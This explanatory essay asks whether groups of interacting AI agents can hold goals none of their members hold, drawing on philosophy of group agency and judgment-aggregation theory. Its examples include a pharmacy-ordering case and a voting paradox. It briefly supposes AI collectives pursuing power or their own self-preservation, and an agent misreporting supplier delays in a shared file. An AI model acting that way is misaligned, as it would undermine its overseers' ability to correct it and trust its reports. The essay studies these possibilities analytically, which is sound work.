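# Can a system of many interacting AI agents have goals none of its members hold?

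## What it means for a group to have a goal its members lack

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that act in the same environment and respond to one another. Engineers usually specify such a system one agent at a time, giving each its own instructions and measure of success. But the system's behaviour also depends on how the agents interact, which raises the question of whether the system can steer towards an outcome that none of them is trying to bring about.

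Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine a large social networking site that runs a group of moderation bots. Each bot has a narrow job, either to increase user engagement or to filter out unwanted posts, and neither job involves politics. Yet together the bots subtly and systematically shift users' political views. One could describe this as a group of bots with a political goal, or as a side effect of many bots doing what their programmers asked. Whether the first description is true depends on what it takes for a group to have a goal.

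An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps to complete a task. Today it is usually a language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it) with software tools that let it search the web, run code or place orders. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a person states the task and approves some of the steps, while the agents divide the task, delegate parts of it and share what they find. By early 2025, Hammond and colleagues could already cite groups of AI agents that traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) finds a weakness in many current systems, which is that agents may communicate fluently but lack a shared understanding of what the goals are or who depends on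 whom. So when a group of agents produces a particular outcome, a common plan is only one possible explanation.

### Steering towards an outcome

A goal here means an outcome that a system steers towards, adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares leading definitions of an AI agent, all of which include some kind of goal-directed behaviour. William James illustrated the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on luck, while Romeo can vary his path to reach the same end.

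The philosopher Ernest Nagel later split this idea into two properties, which Okasha (2022) discusses in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that a system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means that it makes up for disturbances along the way. The human body shows both in keeping the water content of the blood near 90%. When a person drinks a litre of water or sweats it out, the kidneys and muscles change the rates at which they remove and release water until the level is restored.

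A thermostat is persistent in a limited way. If someone opens a window in winter, it keeps the boiler on for longer. But it has only one way to warm the room, and if the boiler breaks, it will go on closing the same switch all night. Miehling and colleagues exclude it from what they call functional agency for this sort of reason. It acts towards an objective, but it doesn't represent how its actions lead to outcomes or change its behaviour when that link changes, and their definition requires all three.

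An avalanche is a hard case because it seems to have some plasticity and persistence. It reaches the valley floor from many points on the slope, and it flows round boulders. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* raises the same problem with a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it but which nobody would credit with a goal. Nagel tried to rule such cases out by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum whose steel bob hangs above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism pull the bob back independently, yet the pendulum has no more of a goal than it had without the magnet. He concludes that any purely descriptive test will fail. That may be too pessimistic, but the examples do show that returning to the same state is weak evidence of a goal. A detour that first leads away from the destination, like Romeo's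 climb, is better evidence. Avalanches don't make such detours, since snow in a hollow does not climb the ridge to reach the valley beyond.

If one gate is locked while a crowd is leaving a stadium, people turn back and leave by another, so the stadium still empties. The crowd passes the test that the avalanche fails. But everyone in it wants to go home, and their separate efforts to do so fully explain the crowd's flexibility. The same crowd may also produce a crush at a narrow gate, but if the gate is widened, the crush disappears and nobody does anything to bring it back. A group's response to change can therefore show that a goal is being pursued without showing whether the group itself has that goal or only the people in it do.

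### Looking inside and predicting from outside

There are two main ways to justify saying that a system has a goal. One is to find something inside the system that represents an outcome and guides the system's behaviour. The other is to show that treating the system as if it wanted that outcome predicts its behaviour well.

The second approach comes mostly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but neither is workable in practice for a good chess computer. The player can instead predict the move by assuming that the machine has the goal of winning and some information about the board, and then working out the best move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and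 the calculation is the same whether or not the machine "really" has desires.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers the objection that this view gives goals to everything. A lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is, but attributing that desire to it gives no predictive power, since everyone already knew that it would stay put. He also rejects the idea that goals exist only in the observer's mind. Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless different movements would have placed the same order for shares. Once the intentional stance works for a system, Dennett looks for inner states to interpret as representations, according to their role in regulating what the system does.

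Okasha gives more weight to a system's internal states, arguing that its behaviour is far from enough to determine its goal. He cites the Portia spider, which seems to plan because it hunts by making long detours that take its prey out of sight. Experiments found that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. A detour is therefore not decisive evidence of a goal, and Okasha thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

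A system's goals can also be hard to identify from its inner states. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. Many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so networks with the same goal may have no identifiable pattern of weights in common. This was a toy experiment on raw weights, and examining what a network computes while it runs can be more informative. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with a language model that had to move through a grid of walls to a goal square. From the model's internal activity they could decode a coarse map that showed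 roughly where the goal was. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. An observer who saw only the moves might have attributed those errors to weak pursuit of the goal rather than to an inaccurate map. But editing the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it is still unclear how much the map guides the moves.

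Looking inside a group is harder still, because a representation of its goal might sit in one member, in a shared file, or in pieces across many messages. Hammond and colleagues note that methods for reading the goals of a single AI system may not work for groups. They follow Dennett in ascribing goals only where doing so helps with prediction. By that standard, the moderation bots have a political goal if assuming one predicts their joint behaviour better than the alternatives. Someone who shares Okasha's view will also want to know what in the system represents the political outcome, and so could agree with Hammond and colleagues on every observation and still disagree about whether the bots have the goal.

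### Four explanations of the same drift

Suppose that the users' politics really do shift. At least four different things could be going on.

The bots may share a goal. If the site's owner has told every bot to favour one party, the group steers towards that party's success because each bot does, as in the example of the crowd going home.

An outcome that no member aimed at may be a compromise between the members' goals, even though it can look like a new goal that belongs to the group. For example, one bot promotes heated political posts because they hold attention, another pushes them down because users complain, and the posts settle halfway down the page. Neither bot was aiming at that position, but their two aims together explain it, and if one bot gets more influence over the page, the posts move in the direction it favors.

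The drift may be a pattern with no goal behind it. Angry posts attract replies, most of this month's angry posts come from one political camp, and what users read influences them. If next month's news is different and the drift reverses, nothing in the system works to restore it. The crush at the stadium gate is a pattern of this kind.

Or the group may have an emergent goal, one that no member holds and no designer assigned. The bots would then keep producing the same political shift even as their behaviour changed. If someone stopped them from promoting one topic, the shift would resume through another.

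Even that would not settle the matter, because bots that cared only about engagement would also move on to the next heated topic. Okasha discusses a parallel case in biology. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day as the light changes, which probably helps them avoid predators. Light and danger normally go together, but an experimenter can separate them with a lamp, and the plankton then respond to the light rather than the danger. The equivalent test for the bots would be to let them gain just as much engagement from posts about gardening. If the political shift stops, it was a by-product of the search for engagement. If the bots keep it going even when they lose engagement by doing so, the case for a political goal becomes much stronger.

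The phrase "no member holds it" can mean that no member wants the outcome for its own sake. A bot might work out that people with more extreme views post more often, and push users towards extremes to raise engagement. It would be aiming for the political shift, but only as a means. The agent that Arghal and colleagues studied treated a key this way, fetching it in every run where a locked door blocked the path to the goal. The phrase can also have a stronger meaning, that no member considers the outcome at all, so that nothing in any bot's instructions, plans or internal states concerns politics. Someone who inspected the bots one at a time could find the plan in the first case but would find nothing about politics in the second.

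Some cases fall in between. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A bot might likewise favour posts with a certain tone that happens to be typical of one party. Whether the bot has the political outcome "in view" then depends partly on how finely one describes its goal.

A goal that a designer assigns to a group is not emergent, even if no member knows about it. A company could divide a lobbying campaign among agents so that one collects addresses, another drafts letters and a third sends them, and none has any information about the campaign's purpose. The group then has a goal its members lack, even on the stronger reading, but the company chose that goal. Miehling and colleagues make a related distinction between autonomy about means and autonomy about ends, and their definition of agency requires only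 the first. A group could be very inventive about how to carry out its assignment without acquiring a goal of its own.

### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

Hammond and colleagues discuss this under the heading of emergent agency. They call a behaviour emergent when a whole exhibits it but none of its interacting parts does when viewed individually, and they distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A capability is something the group can do. For example, one AI system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals could together design dangerous new compounds, which none of them could do alone. They could have this capability without steering towards dangerous compounds or finding another way if someone blocked the first. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) likewise distinguishes collective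 intelligence, which is mainly about solving problems, from the question of whether a group forms a single agent.

A termite colony shows the difference between a collective capability and a collective goal. The colony is capable of building a mound proficiently, while a single termite may not be. The goal of building a mound also predicts the colony's behaviour very well, although it might be unreasonable to model any one termite as having that goal. Hammond and colleagues suggest that among more advanced AI agents, such collective goals could include gaining power or competing with other groups. Another possible goal is self-preservation, since agents that come to rely on one another for a task might collectively act to keep the group running, even if no single agent would act to keep itself running.

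Hammond and colleagues add that a group's objectives "supervene on" those of its members. In philosophy, one set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. This is compatible with emergent goals, since a group's goal can depend entirely on what the members want without being something that any of them wants. Taken strictly, though, the claim implies that two groups whose members have the same objectives must have the same group objectives, which seems too strong. If the filtering bots act before the promoting bots instead of after them, the site may end up with quite different content. In their discussion of networks, Hammond and colleagues warn that minor changes in how agents are connected can transform the behaviour of the whole group. A safer claim is that a group's goals depend on its members' objectives and how the members interact.

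They describe their discussion of emergent agency as quite speculative. Writing in early 2025, they knew of no example among advanced AI agents such as those that run on language models. As a demonstration, they cited a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination. Engineers designed those robots to build, so the swarm's goal was assigned, by the definition used here.

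## When philosophers count a group as an agent

Philosophers debated whether groups can have goals long before AI agents existed, mostly with firms, courts and states in mind. Their arguments can establish what conditions a group would have to meet to have goals, but only observation and experiment can show whether a particular group of AI agents meets them.

To compare the accounts, suppose that ten AI agents order stock for a chain of pharmacies. One forecasts demand, four place orders, two check invoices, two arrange deliveries and one answers complaints from the shops. Their roles are fixed, and they all work from a shared task file that contains current stock levels, a target level for each product, notes on suppliers and a list of jobs to do. The owner has told them to keep the shelves full at a reasonable cost and has expressed no preference among suppliers.

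After a few months, nearly all the orders go to one wholesaler, Alder. When the owner limits the size of any single order, the agents send Alder several smaller ones. When Alder runs out of a product, they buy a substitute from Alder, although a rival has the original in stock. Nothing in any agent's instructions or reasoning concerns keeping Alder as a supplier. Could the group still have the goal of keeping Alder?

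### Three conditions for agency

The best-known defence of group agents is Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), which treats some groups as literal agents. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) restates their three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. List's example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. The conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so an animal, a robot or an organisation could meet them.

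A crowd of pedestrians does not count as an agent. Each pedestrian has a destination and a view of the street, but the crowd as a whole has no equivalent of either, and List sees no explanatory benefit in treating it as an agent. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They act together and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers.

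A firm may count as an agent because of how it is organised. Its accounts represent its situation, its board sets aims, and its departments act on both. Its members can disagree bitterly about the aims, as long as explaining the firm's overall behaviour still requires treating it as an agent.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, shows what organisation adds to a group with the example of strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water. None of them can manage a rescue alone, so they form a human chain and pull the child out. They have acted together for a common goal, but Pettit thinks that nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan those individuals would have come up with. A company or a church, by contrast,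 has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, and these procedures survive changes of staff. There is therefore a fact about what it would do in other situations, at least within the range it is organised to handle.

The pharmacy group is more like the company than the beach party. If a delivery van breaks down, the delivery agents book another, someone updates the file and the ordering agents adjust. The owner could replace any of the ten with a fresh copy and the work would go on. The stock levels in the file represent how things are, the target levels represent how things should be, and the agents act to close the gap. By List and Pettit's conditions, the group is therefore plausibly an agent whose goal is to keep the shelves full.

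However, the owner assigned that goal, and a group can be an agent without having every goal its behaviour suggests. The file contains no target for business with Alder. Its favourable notes about Alder's reliability are closer to beliefs than to desires. Someone who always uses the same bakery because they believe it is the cheapest needn't have the goal of supporting it.

The file has a larger role in Pettit's account of how a group forms its attitudes. He argues that a group agent needs a voice that its members accept as settling what the group thinks and wants. Because the members act on what this voice says, its words form the group's attitudes rather than report ones the group already had. The target levels work the same way, because 200 boxes of aspirin becomes the group's target when someone enters it in the file and the others act on it.

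But one of the ten agents might write every entry while the other nine obey. Pettit concedes that where a single spokesperson dictates everything, one might see only an individual who has recruited others to pursue his or her own desires. The same doubt applies to the many AI systems in which a lead agent directs several helpers, because the apparent group goal may be just the lead agent's goal.

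Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could form. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but that undertaking seems to be something only an existing group agent could do. The puzzle is less pressing for the pharmacy group, because an engineer set up its roles and its file, but it would arise again for AI agents that organised themselves.

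### Insects and employees

Pettit further requires that the members of a human group knowingly go along with their part in it. They may do so unwillingly, like a worker whose only alternative is starvation, and they may understand the organisation badly. But they must at least foresee that their actions contribute to the group's performance.

Pettit counts an ant colony or a beehive as a group agent because it pursues discernible goals even as its nesting sites, food and enemies change. The ants and bees are agents too, but they follow a more or less mechanical programme over which they have no discretion. Pettit thinks humans can't form a group agent in this way, because people regard whatever they contribute to a group as their own action, which others could in principle blame them for or ask them to justify.

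An invoice checker that compares two numbers and writes "approved" resembles an ant, while an agent that reads the whole file, works out what the team is trying to do and adjusts its work accordingly is more like an employee. Pettit's reason for the condition he sets for human groups concerns how people think about responsibility, and it is unclear whether anything similar holds for a language model. If AI agents can combine as ants do, his theory leaves room for a group agent whose members do not know it exists. That would be the most favourable case for an emergent goal in the strong sense, where no member considers the outcome.

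### Applying the account to AI

List's argument for taking group agents literally rests on how scientists explain things. Physicists accept that gravity is real because they can't explain certain phenomena without it. Economists similarly explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. List concludes that if we can't make sense of an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for believing that it is one, which a better theory could later remove.

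The argument justifies calling a group an agent only when that description is indispensable. Economists have had generations to find out how well it works for firms. For a group of AI agents, someone would have to show in each case that explaining the group in terms of its members leaves something out.

In the 2021 paper, List mainly compares organisations with single AI systems such as driverless cars and trading programs. Both are non-human agents that can make decisions with serious consequences, and he suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence. He notes that research on multi-agent systems has usually focused more on how the agents interact than on whether the whole system becomes an agent. A group of AI agents combines the two things he compares, since it is an organisation with artificial members.

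Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, present a conversation with List from October 2026 about swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that work together. Matija Franklin, who researches agent safety at Google DeepMind, had gone back to *Group Agency* because a multi-agent system can be more competent than any agent in it. List repeated the three conditions and said that only suitably organised collectives can satisfy them. He said a crowd flowing through a public space might have emergent properties, but that does not make it a group agent. So a swarm's size, or the surprising patterns it produces, would not be enough to make it one. List called group agents arguably humanity's first artificial agents, with the Catholic Church as one of the oldest survivors. He offered the long debate about them as a template for thinking about AI, though he did not suggest that all of it carries over.

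He also described a study from the 1990s that bears on Franklin's point about competence. Nicholas Miller, a voting theorist, used multiple-choice exams from the University of Maryland to construct an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better on average than the real ones. Combining judgments can produce an ability that few or none of the members have. But the imaginary student is only a list of popular answers, and it isn't trying to pass the exam. A swarm could likewise solve problems beyond any of its members without having a goal of its own.

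### Goals that members have to know about

Other philosophers start from the minds of the people who act together. On Michael Bratman's theory, set out in *Shared Agency* (2014), two people who paint a house together each intend that they paint it. Each also intends that the other's intention play a part in their doing so. Their detailed plans have to fit together, so if one insists on red and the other on blue, they have to settle that before they carry on. All this is common knowledge between them. Their reasons may differ, since one may want to sell the house and the other may just like painting. Fourie (2026) writes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Bratman derives shared agency from interlocking individual intentions without positing a group mind.

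The pharmacy agents might share an intention to keep the shelves full, if each has some grasp of the joint task and fits its plans to those of the others. But none of them intends that they keep Alder as a supplier, so they lack the interlocking intentions that Bratman's conditions require. Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and allows that there may be other ways to have one, so failing to meet them does not prove that the group lacks the goal of keeping Alder. However, his theory does not explain what such a goal would consist of.

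Margaret Gilbert thinks that individual intentions are not enough, however well they interlock. If two people have agreed to go for a walk together and one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to complain. In her view, this is because they have made a joint commitment to walk together "as a body", and neither can cancel that commitment alone. She calls people who are jointly committed a plural subject. A reading group can even be jointly committed to an interpretation of a poem that none of its members personally finds convincing.

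Gilbert can therefore accept a group goal that no member wants. The ten agents might all have agreed to a plan that each, asked separately, would rank second. She would find it much harder to accept a goal that no member has ever considered, because the parties to a joint commitment have to express their readiness to take it on. The pharmacy agents have never expressed any readiness to stand by Alder. Even for the goal of full shelves, one would need to decide whether an AI agent that starts work because of its instructions has committed itself to anything.

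### Group talk as shorthand

Kirk Ludwig's *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) begins with the grammar of sentences about groups. "We lifted the table" can mean that each of us lifted it in turn, or that we all contributed to a single lifting. Ludwig argues that the second reading requires only one event with several agents, not an additional agent called "we". Similarly, "the ten agents kept Alder in business" can be true because all ten contributed to that result, even if neither the group nor any agent had it as a goal.

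Ludwig belongs to a long individualist tradition. Fourie cites H. D. Lewis, who argued in 1948 that only individuals act and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Fourie also discusses Manuel Velasquez, who holds that people have intrinsic intentionality (roughly, thoughts and purposes that are literally about something) because they have conscious minds to hold them. Velasquez thinks organisations have only "as-if" intentionality, because people describe them by analogy with humans or decide to treat them as if they had thoughts and purposes, as the law does.

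Velasquez meant his distinction to separate firms from the people in them, and it works less well for AI. If AI agents are not conscious, each of the ten also has only as-if purposes. His argument would then rule out literal goals for the members for the same reason it rules them out for the group. Someone who accepts that a single AI agent has goals will need a different objection to saying that a group of ten has them.

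Ludwig's analysis doesn't depend on consciousness, so it avoids this problem. It can also account for fixed roles, since an ordering agent can buy for the pharmacies because the owner has authorized it to. But showing that we can understand a sentence about a group without assuming a group agent doesn't show that no group agent exists. If orders to Alder kept recovering from interference in ways that the agents' separate aims didn't explain, an account of what the sentence means wouldn't explain the recovery either.

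### When prediction is enough

Deborah Tollefsen takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Groups as Agents* (2015) she defends interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if people can successfully make sense of its behaviour by attributing them. She applies Dennett's intentional stance to organisations and concludes that some really do have beliefs and intentions. A company can have beliefs even though it has no brain and its beliefs have no single location, because on this view a person's beliefs aren't objects inside the head either.

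Tollefsen's view therefore suits cases in which nobody can find a goal in any one member. An observer who assumed that the pharmacy group wanted to stay with Alder could have predicted the smaller orders and the substitute products. But suppose the invoice checkers query any invoice with an unfamiliar layout, and the ordering agents avoid suppliers whose invoices often raise queries. An observer who knew this could have made the same predictions without assuming a goal. So a few correct predictions are not enough to justify attributing a goal to the group. The attribution has to keep predicting correctly where other explanations fail.

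In a paper on List and Pettit's theory, Lars Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict or explain their behaviour, though he accepts that it may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do. His main reason is that members act strategically towards one another. Suppose that one pharmacy agent's score depends on low delivery costs and that it exaggerates the delays of distant suppliers in the shared file. The file would then mislead an observer about what the group will do next, and the observer would do better to consider that agent's own goal.

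The strength of this argument depends on how the group works. Ten agents with narrow roles and no stake in the outcome have little reason to manipulate one another, so one might predict them quite well as a unit. Agents that represent competing companies or receive separate rewards are much more like the groups that worry Moen.

### The charge of fiction

Someone could find talk of group agents useful and still regard them as fictions. Pettit's *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014) replies to three versions of this view. Some critics consider the talk metaphorical, as when a sailor says that the sea is angry. Others think that the agency really belongs to a particular person or people, for whom the group is a front. Still others hold that social theory can do without group agents, a view Moen takes about prediction.

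Pettit uses a result about voting to argue that groups are not just fronts for their members. Even if every member's views are consistent, majority votes on connected questions can leave the group with an inconsistent position. To act rationally, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so its mind can't simply be a copy of theirs. In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, Pettit adds that the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments with others.

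His later paper explains why commitment matters. A person who says "I intend to come" and then stays away can claim that they misread their own mind. A group can't make this excuse, because the words of its authorised voice give it the intention. It can also promise not to change its mind if it has enough to gain from others' trust. By this standard, the pharmacy group might show that it is an agent by promising a shop, through the complaints agent, a delivery on Friday and then rearranging the work of the other nine agents to keep the promise.

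Pettit goes further, holding that in practice only evidence of such dealings with others can establish a group's agency. That may be reasonable for companies, but it is a poor way to look for emergent goals, because nobody can announce a goal on the group's behalf if no member has considered it. The pharmacy group could keep all its promises to the shops without the owner learning anything about Alder.

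Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, denies that group agents exist. She starts from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved. When people run to the same shelter in a storm, each has a separate intention. When early humans hunted an antelope together, they had a common goal, and each knew their own role and their partner's. Later, as groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else, shared norms took the place of personal agreements. Spiegel holds that in all these cases individuals synchronise their intentions without bringing anything further into existence.

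She then responds to List and Pettit's arguments in turn, starting with their claim that treating a group as one agent gives simpler explanations. Spiegel replies that a simpler description isn't evidence of a further thing. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, are simpler than those of statistical mechanics but reduce to them. List and Pettit also hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, but that the group can hold views its members don't share. Spiegel thinks this adds nothing to the mathematics. If a voting rule produces an inconsistent result, one can change the rule or admit that the individuals have failed to form a group, and neither option requires a group mind. Finally, List and Pettit argue that some wrongs would go unpunished if nobody could hold the group itself responsible. Spiegel's example is the penalty of about five billion dollars that US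 regulators imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. She accepts that such penalties may be practical, but points out that the cost can fall on employees who knew nothing about the wrongdoing.

Her point about responsibility seems right, since a convenient legal device does not prove that a group has a mind. Her comparison with thermodynamics helps her case less. Physicists explain temperature through the motion of particles and still regard it as a real property of a gas. Likewise, fully explaining the pharmacy group through its ten members would not show that the group has no goal. List and Pettit themselves deny that group agents involve any mysterious extra force.

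Spiegel does not rule out that AI could help researchers describe more and more collective behaviour in terms of individuals. For groups of AI agents, engineers can already record every message and run the same agent again under different conditions, which nobody can do with a company's staff. It may therefore be harder to show that group goals are indispensable for explaining AI groups than for explaining firms, which favours Spiegel's position.

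### What would count as evidence

Suppose the owner of the pharmacies gives an investigator the complete logs and permission to change anything. A follower of Bratman would search the agents' reasoning for interdependent plans to stay with Alder. For instance, an ordering agent might split an order because it expects the checkers to approve small invoices to further the same plan. A follower of Gilbert would look for a proposal to stay with Alder that the other agents accepted, and perhaps for a complaint when one of them bought elsewhere. If the investigator found either, the group would have a goal that the owner had not assigned. But its members would know about the goal, so it would not be emergent in the strong sense.

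List and Pettit's conditions require the system to have something that works as a motive in its own right. To test for one, the investigator could correct the flattering notes about Alder, replace the agents one at a time and make another wholesaler clearly better for keeping the shelves full. If the orders then moved to the other wholesaler, the attachment to Alder was only a means to the assigned goal, or a habit. If the group kept finding new ways to order from Alder while shelves stood empty, a separate motive would be a serious possibility, and the investigator would want to know what in the file or the agents' exchanges sustained it.

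Tollefsen would not need that last step. She would require that we can predict the group's behaviour in new situations better by assuming it wants to keep Alder than by using rival explanations. To test this, the investigator could ask another wholesaler to copy the layout of Alder's invoices. If orders began going to that wholesaler too, the checkers' dislike of unfamiliar invoices would explain the pattern better than a goal of keeping Alder would.

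No result would persuade Ludwig or Spiegel that there is an eleventh agent with a goal of its own. They could still agree that the ten agents, arranged as they are, reliably send the orders back to Alder. The owner would need the same experiments to find out how to stop them from doing so.

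## How voting can commit a group to what every member rejects

The pharmacy agents never decided anything about Alder, which is partly why it is hard to tell whether keeping it was their goal. A group that votes is easier to study because it has an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns its members' judgments into one judgment for the group. Anyone who knows the rule and the votes can work out the group's decision and check whether any member agrees with it.

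A majority vote on a single yes-or-no question gives the answer that most members gave, but a group's answer can differ from the majority's when it is derived from votes on other questions. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses one of their cases. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach. Another finds no valid contract, though the defendant's conduct would have broken one. The third finds both. Two of the three judges therefore accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two conclude that the defendant is not liable. The defendant wins if the court votes on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two issues and then applies the law, even though every judge has reasoned correctly.

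List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for what it does. In the court, one judge agrees that the defendant is liable. With two premises, there will always be such a member, since any two majorities of the same group share a member. With three premises, there may be nobody who accepts them all. List and Pettit's example is a firm whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, but the pharmacy agents can face the same problem. Suppose three of them must decide whether to start night deliveries, and all agree that the chain should do so only if the shops often run short, night deliveries would help, and the chain can afford them.

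| | Do shops often run short? | Would night deliveries help? | Can the chain afford them? | Start night deliveries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting agent | no | yes | yes | no |
| Delivery agent | yes | no | yes | no |
| Invoice agent | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three agents rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one. If the group votes on the premises and acts on the conclusion that follows from them, it will start night deliveries even though all three agents oppose doing so. This pattern may be rare. If the agents answered the three premises by tossing coins, it would occur in 6 of the 512 possible sets of answers.

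Night deliveries become a goal of the group if it pursues them after the vote, rather than just logging the verdict. For example, if the usual courier turns out not to work at night and the group looks for another, it is steering towards an outcome that none of its members wanted. This is not a compromise, because all three agents already agreed that deliveries should be left alone. However, the agents know about the goal and may each work towards it because the vote obliges them to, so the goal is not emergent in the strong sense.

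### Why no even-handed rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit proved that majority voting shares this defect with a large family of other rules. In their model, each member i accepts a set of propositions Φᵢ, and the rule F turns these sets into a set Φ for the group. The symbol ¬φ means "not φ", and δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts the proposition φ and 0 otherwise. The first three conditions below concern the rule, and the other three concern the group's judgments.

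| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rational members' views. | F is defined for all (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) in which each Φᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which view. | F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members |
| Systematicity | The same pattern of votes gets the same answer on every question. | There is one function f such that φ ∈ Φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1 |
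| Completeness | The group takes a side on every question. | φ ∈ Φ or ¬φ ∈ Φ |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation. | Never both φ ∈ Φ and ¬φ ∈ Φ |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts, if it is on the agenda. | If Φ entails φ, then φ ∈ Φ |

No rule meets all six conditions if the group has at least two members and the agenda contains two separate propositions P and Q, their conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction.

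In the proof, anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so two propositions with equal support must get the same answer. In a three-member group where one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q, the propositions P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. The group must therefore accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which entails the P it did not accept.

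For a larger odd number of members, we can add pairs in which one member accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. With an even number, the votes can be arranged so that "P and Q" and its negation have equal support, and the group must then accept both or neither. The argument does not depend on the threshold being a half, so a rule that required two thirds of the votes on every question would fail too.

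This theorem is about contradiction and does not imply that the group will adopt something every member rejects. It bears on group goals indirectly, because a group that wants to act on its judgments has to keep them consistent. To do so, it must give up at least one of the conditions on its rule or leave some questions open. What it gives up determines whether it can end up with a position of its own.

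People have found systematicity the easiest condition to doubt, because a group may have reason to decide a question of cost differently from a question of law. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) replaced it with a weaker condition, independence. Under independence, the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, but the method may differ from one question to the next. Dietrich and List also added a unanimity principle, which requires the group to accept any proposition that all its members accept. If the questions are connected closely enough, the only complete and consistent rules that satisfy both conditions and work for every combination of rational views are dictatorships, in which the group's judgments are always those of one fixed member.

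"Closely enough" means that the agenda meets three conditions. It must contain three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can be. A second, more technical condition concerns which of these inconsistencies disappear when one negates an even number of the propositions. Finally, a chain of implications must lead from any proposition on the agenda to any other, where each step may use other propositions on the agenda as extra assumptions. Judgments that rank three or more options are connected in this way.

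In the night delivery questions, rejecting a premise leads to rejecting the deliveries, but no chain leads from a rejection to an acceptance. The group can therefore avoid having a dictator by accepting a proposition only if all three agents accept it and rejecting it otherwise, which gives every agent a veto. Under this rule, the group would decide against night deliveries, as every agent wants. But it would also reject all three premises, a combination of views that no agent holds, since each rejects only one.

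In the table, voting on the premises breaks both conditions. It breaks independence because the decision about night deliveries no longer depends on what the agents think about night deliveries. It also breaks unanimity, as any procedure must if it lets a group adopt a goal that all its members reject.

### Ways out

Designers who use premise voting accept those drawbacks because it always delivers an answer. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains that it can be set up to guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent. It can also be more accurate. Suppose that all three premises are true and that each agent judges each of them correctly four times in five, independently of everything else. A single agent then reaches the right conclusion about 51% of the time, a majority vote on the conclusion 52%, and a vote on the premises 72%. If one premise is false, voting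 on the conclusion does slightly better, at 96% against 92%. So a decision that every member opposes may be correct, because each member can make a different mistake and the vote can correct all of them.

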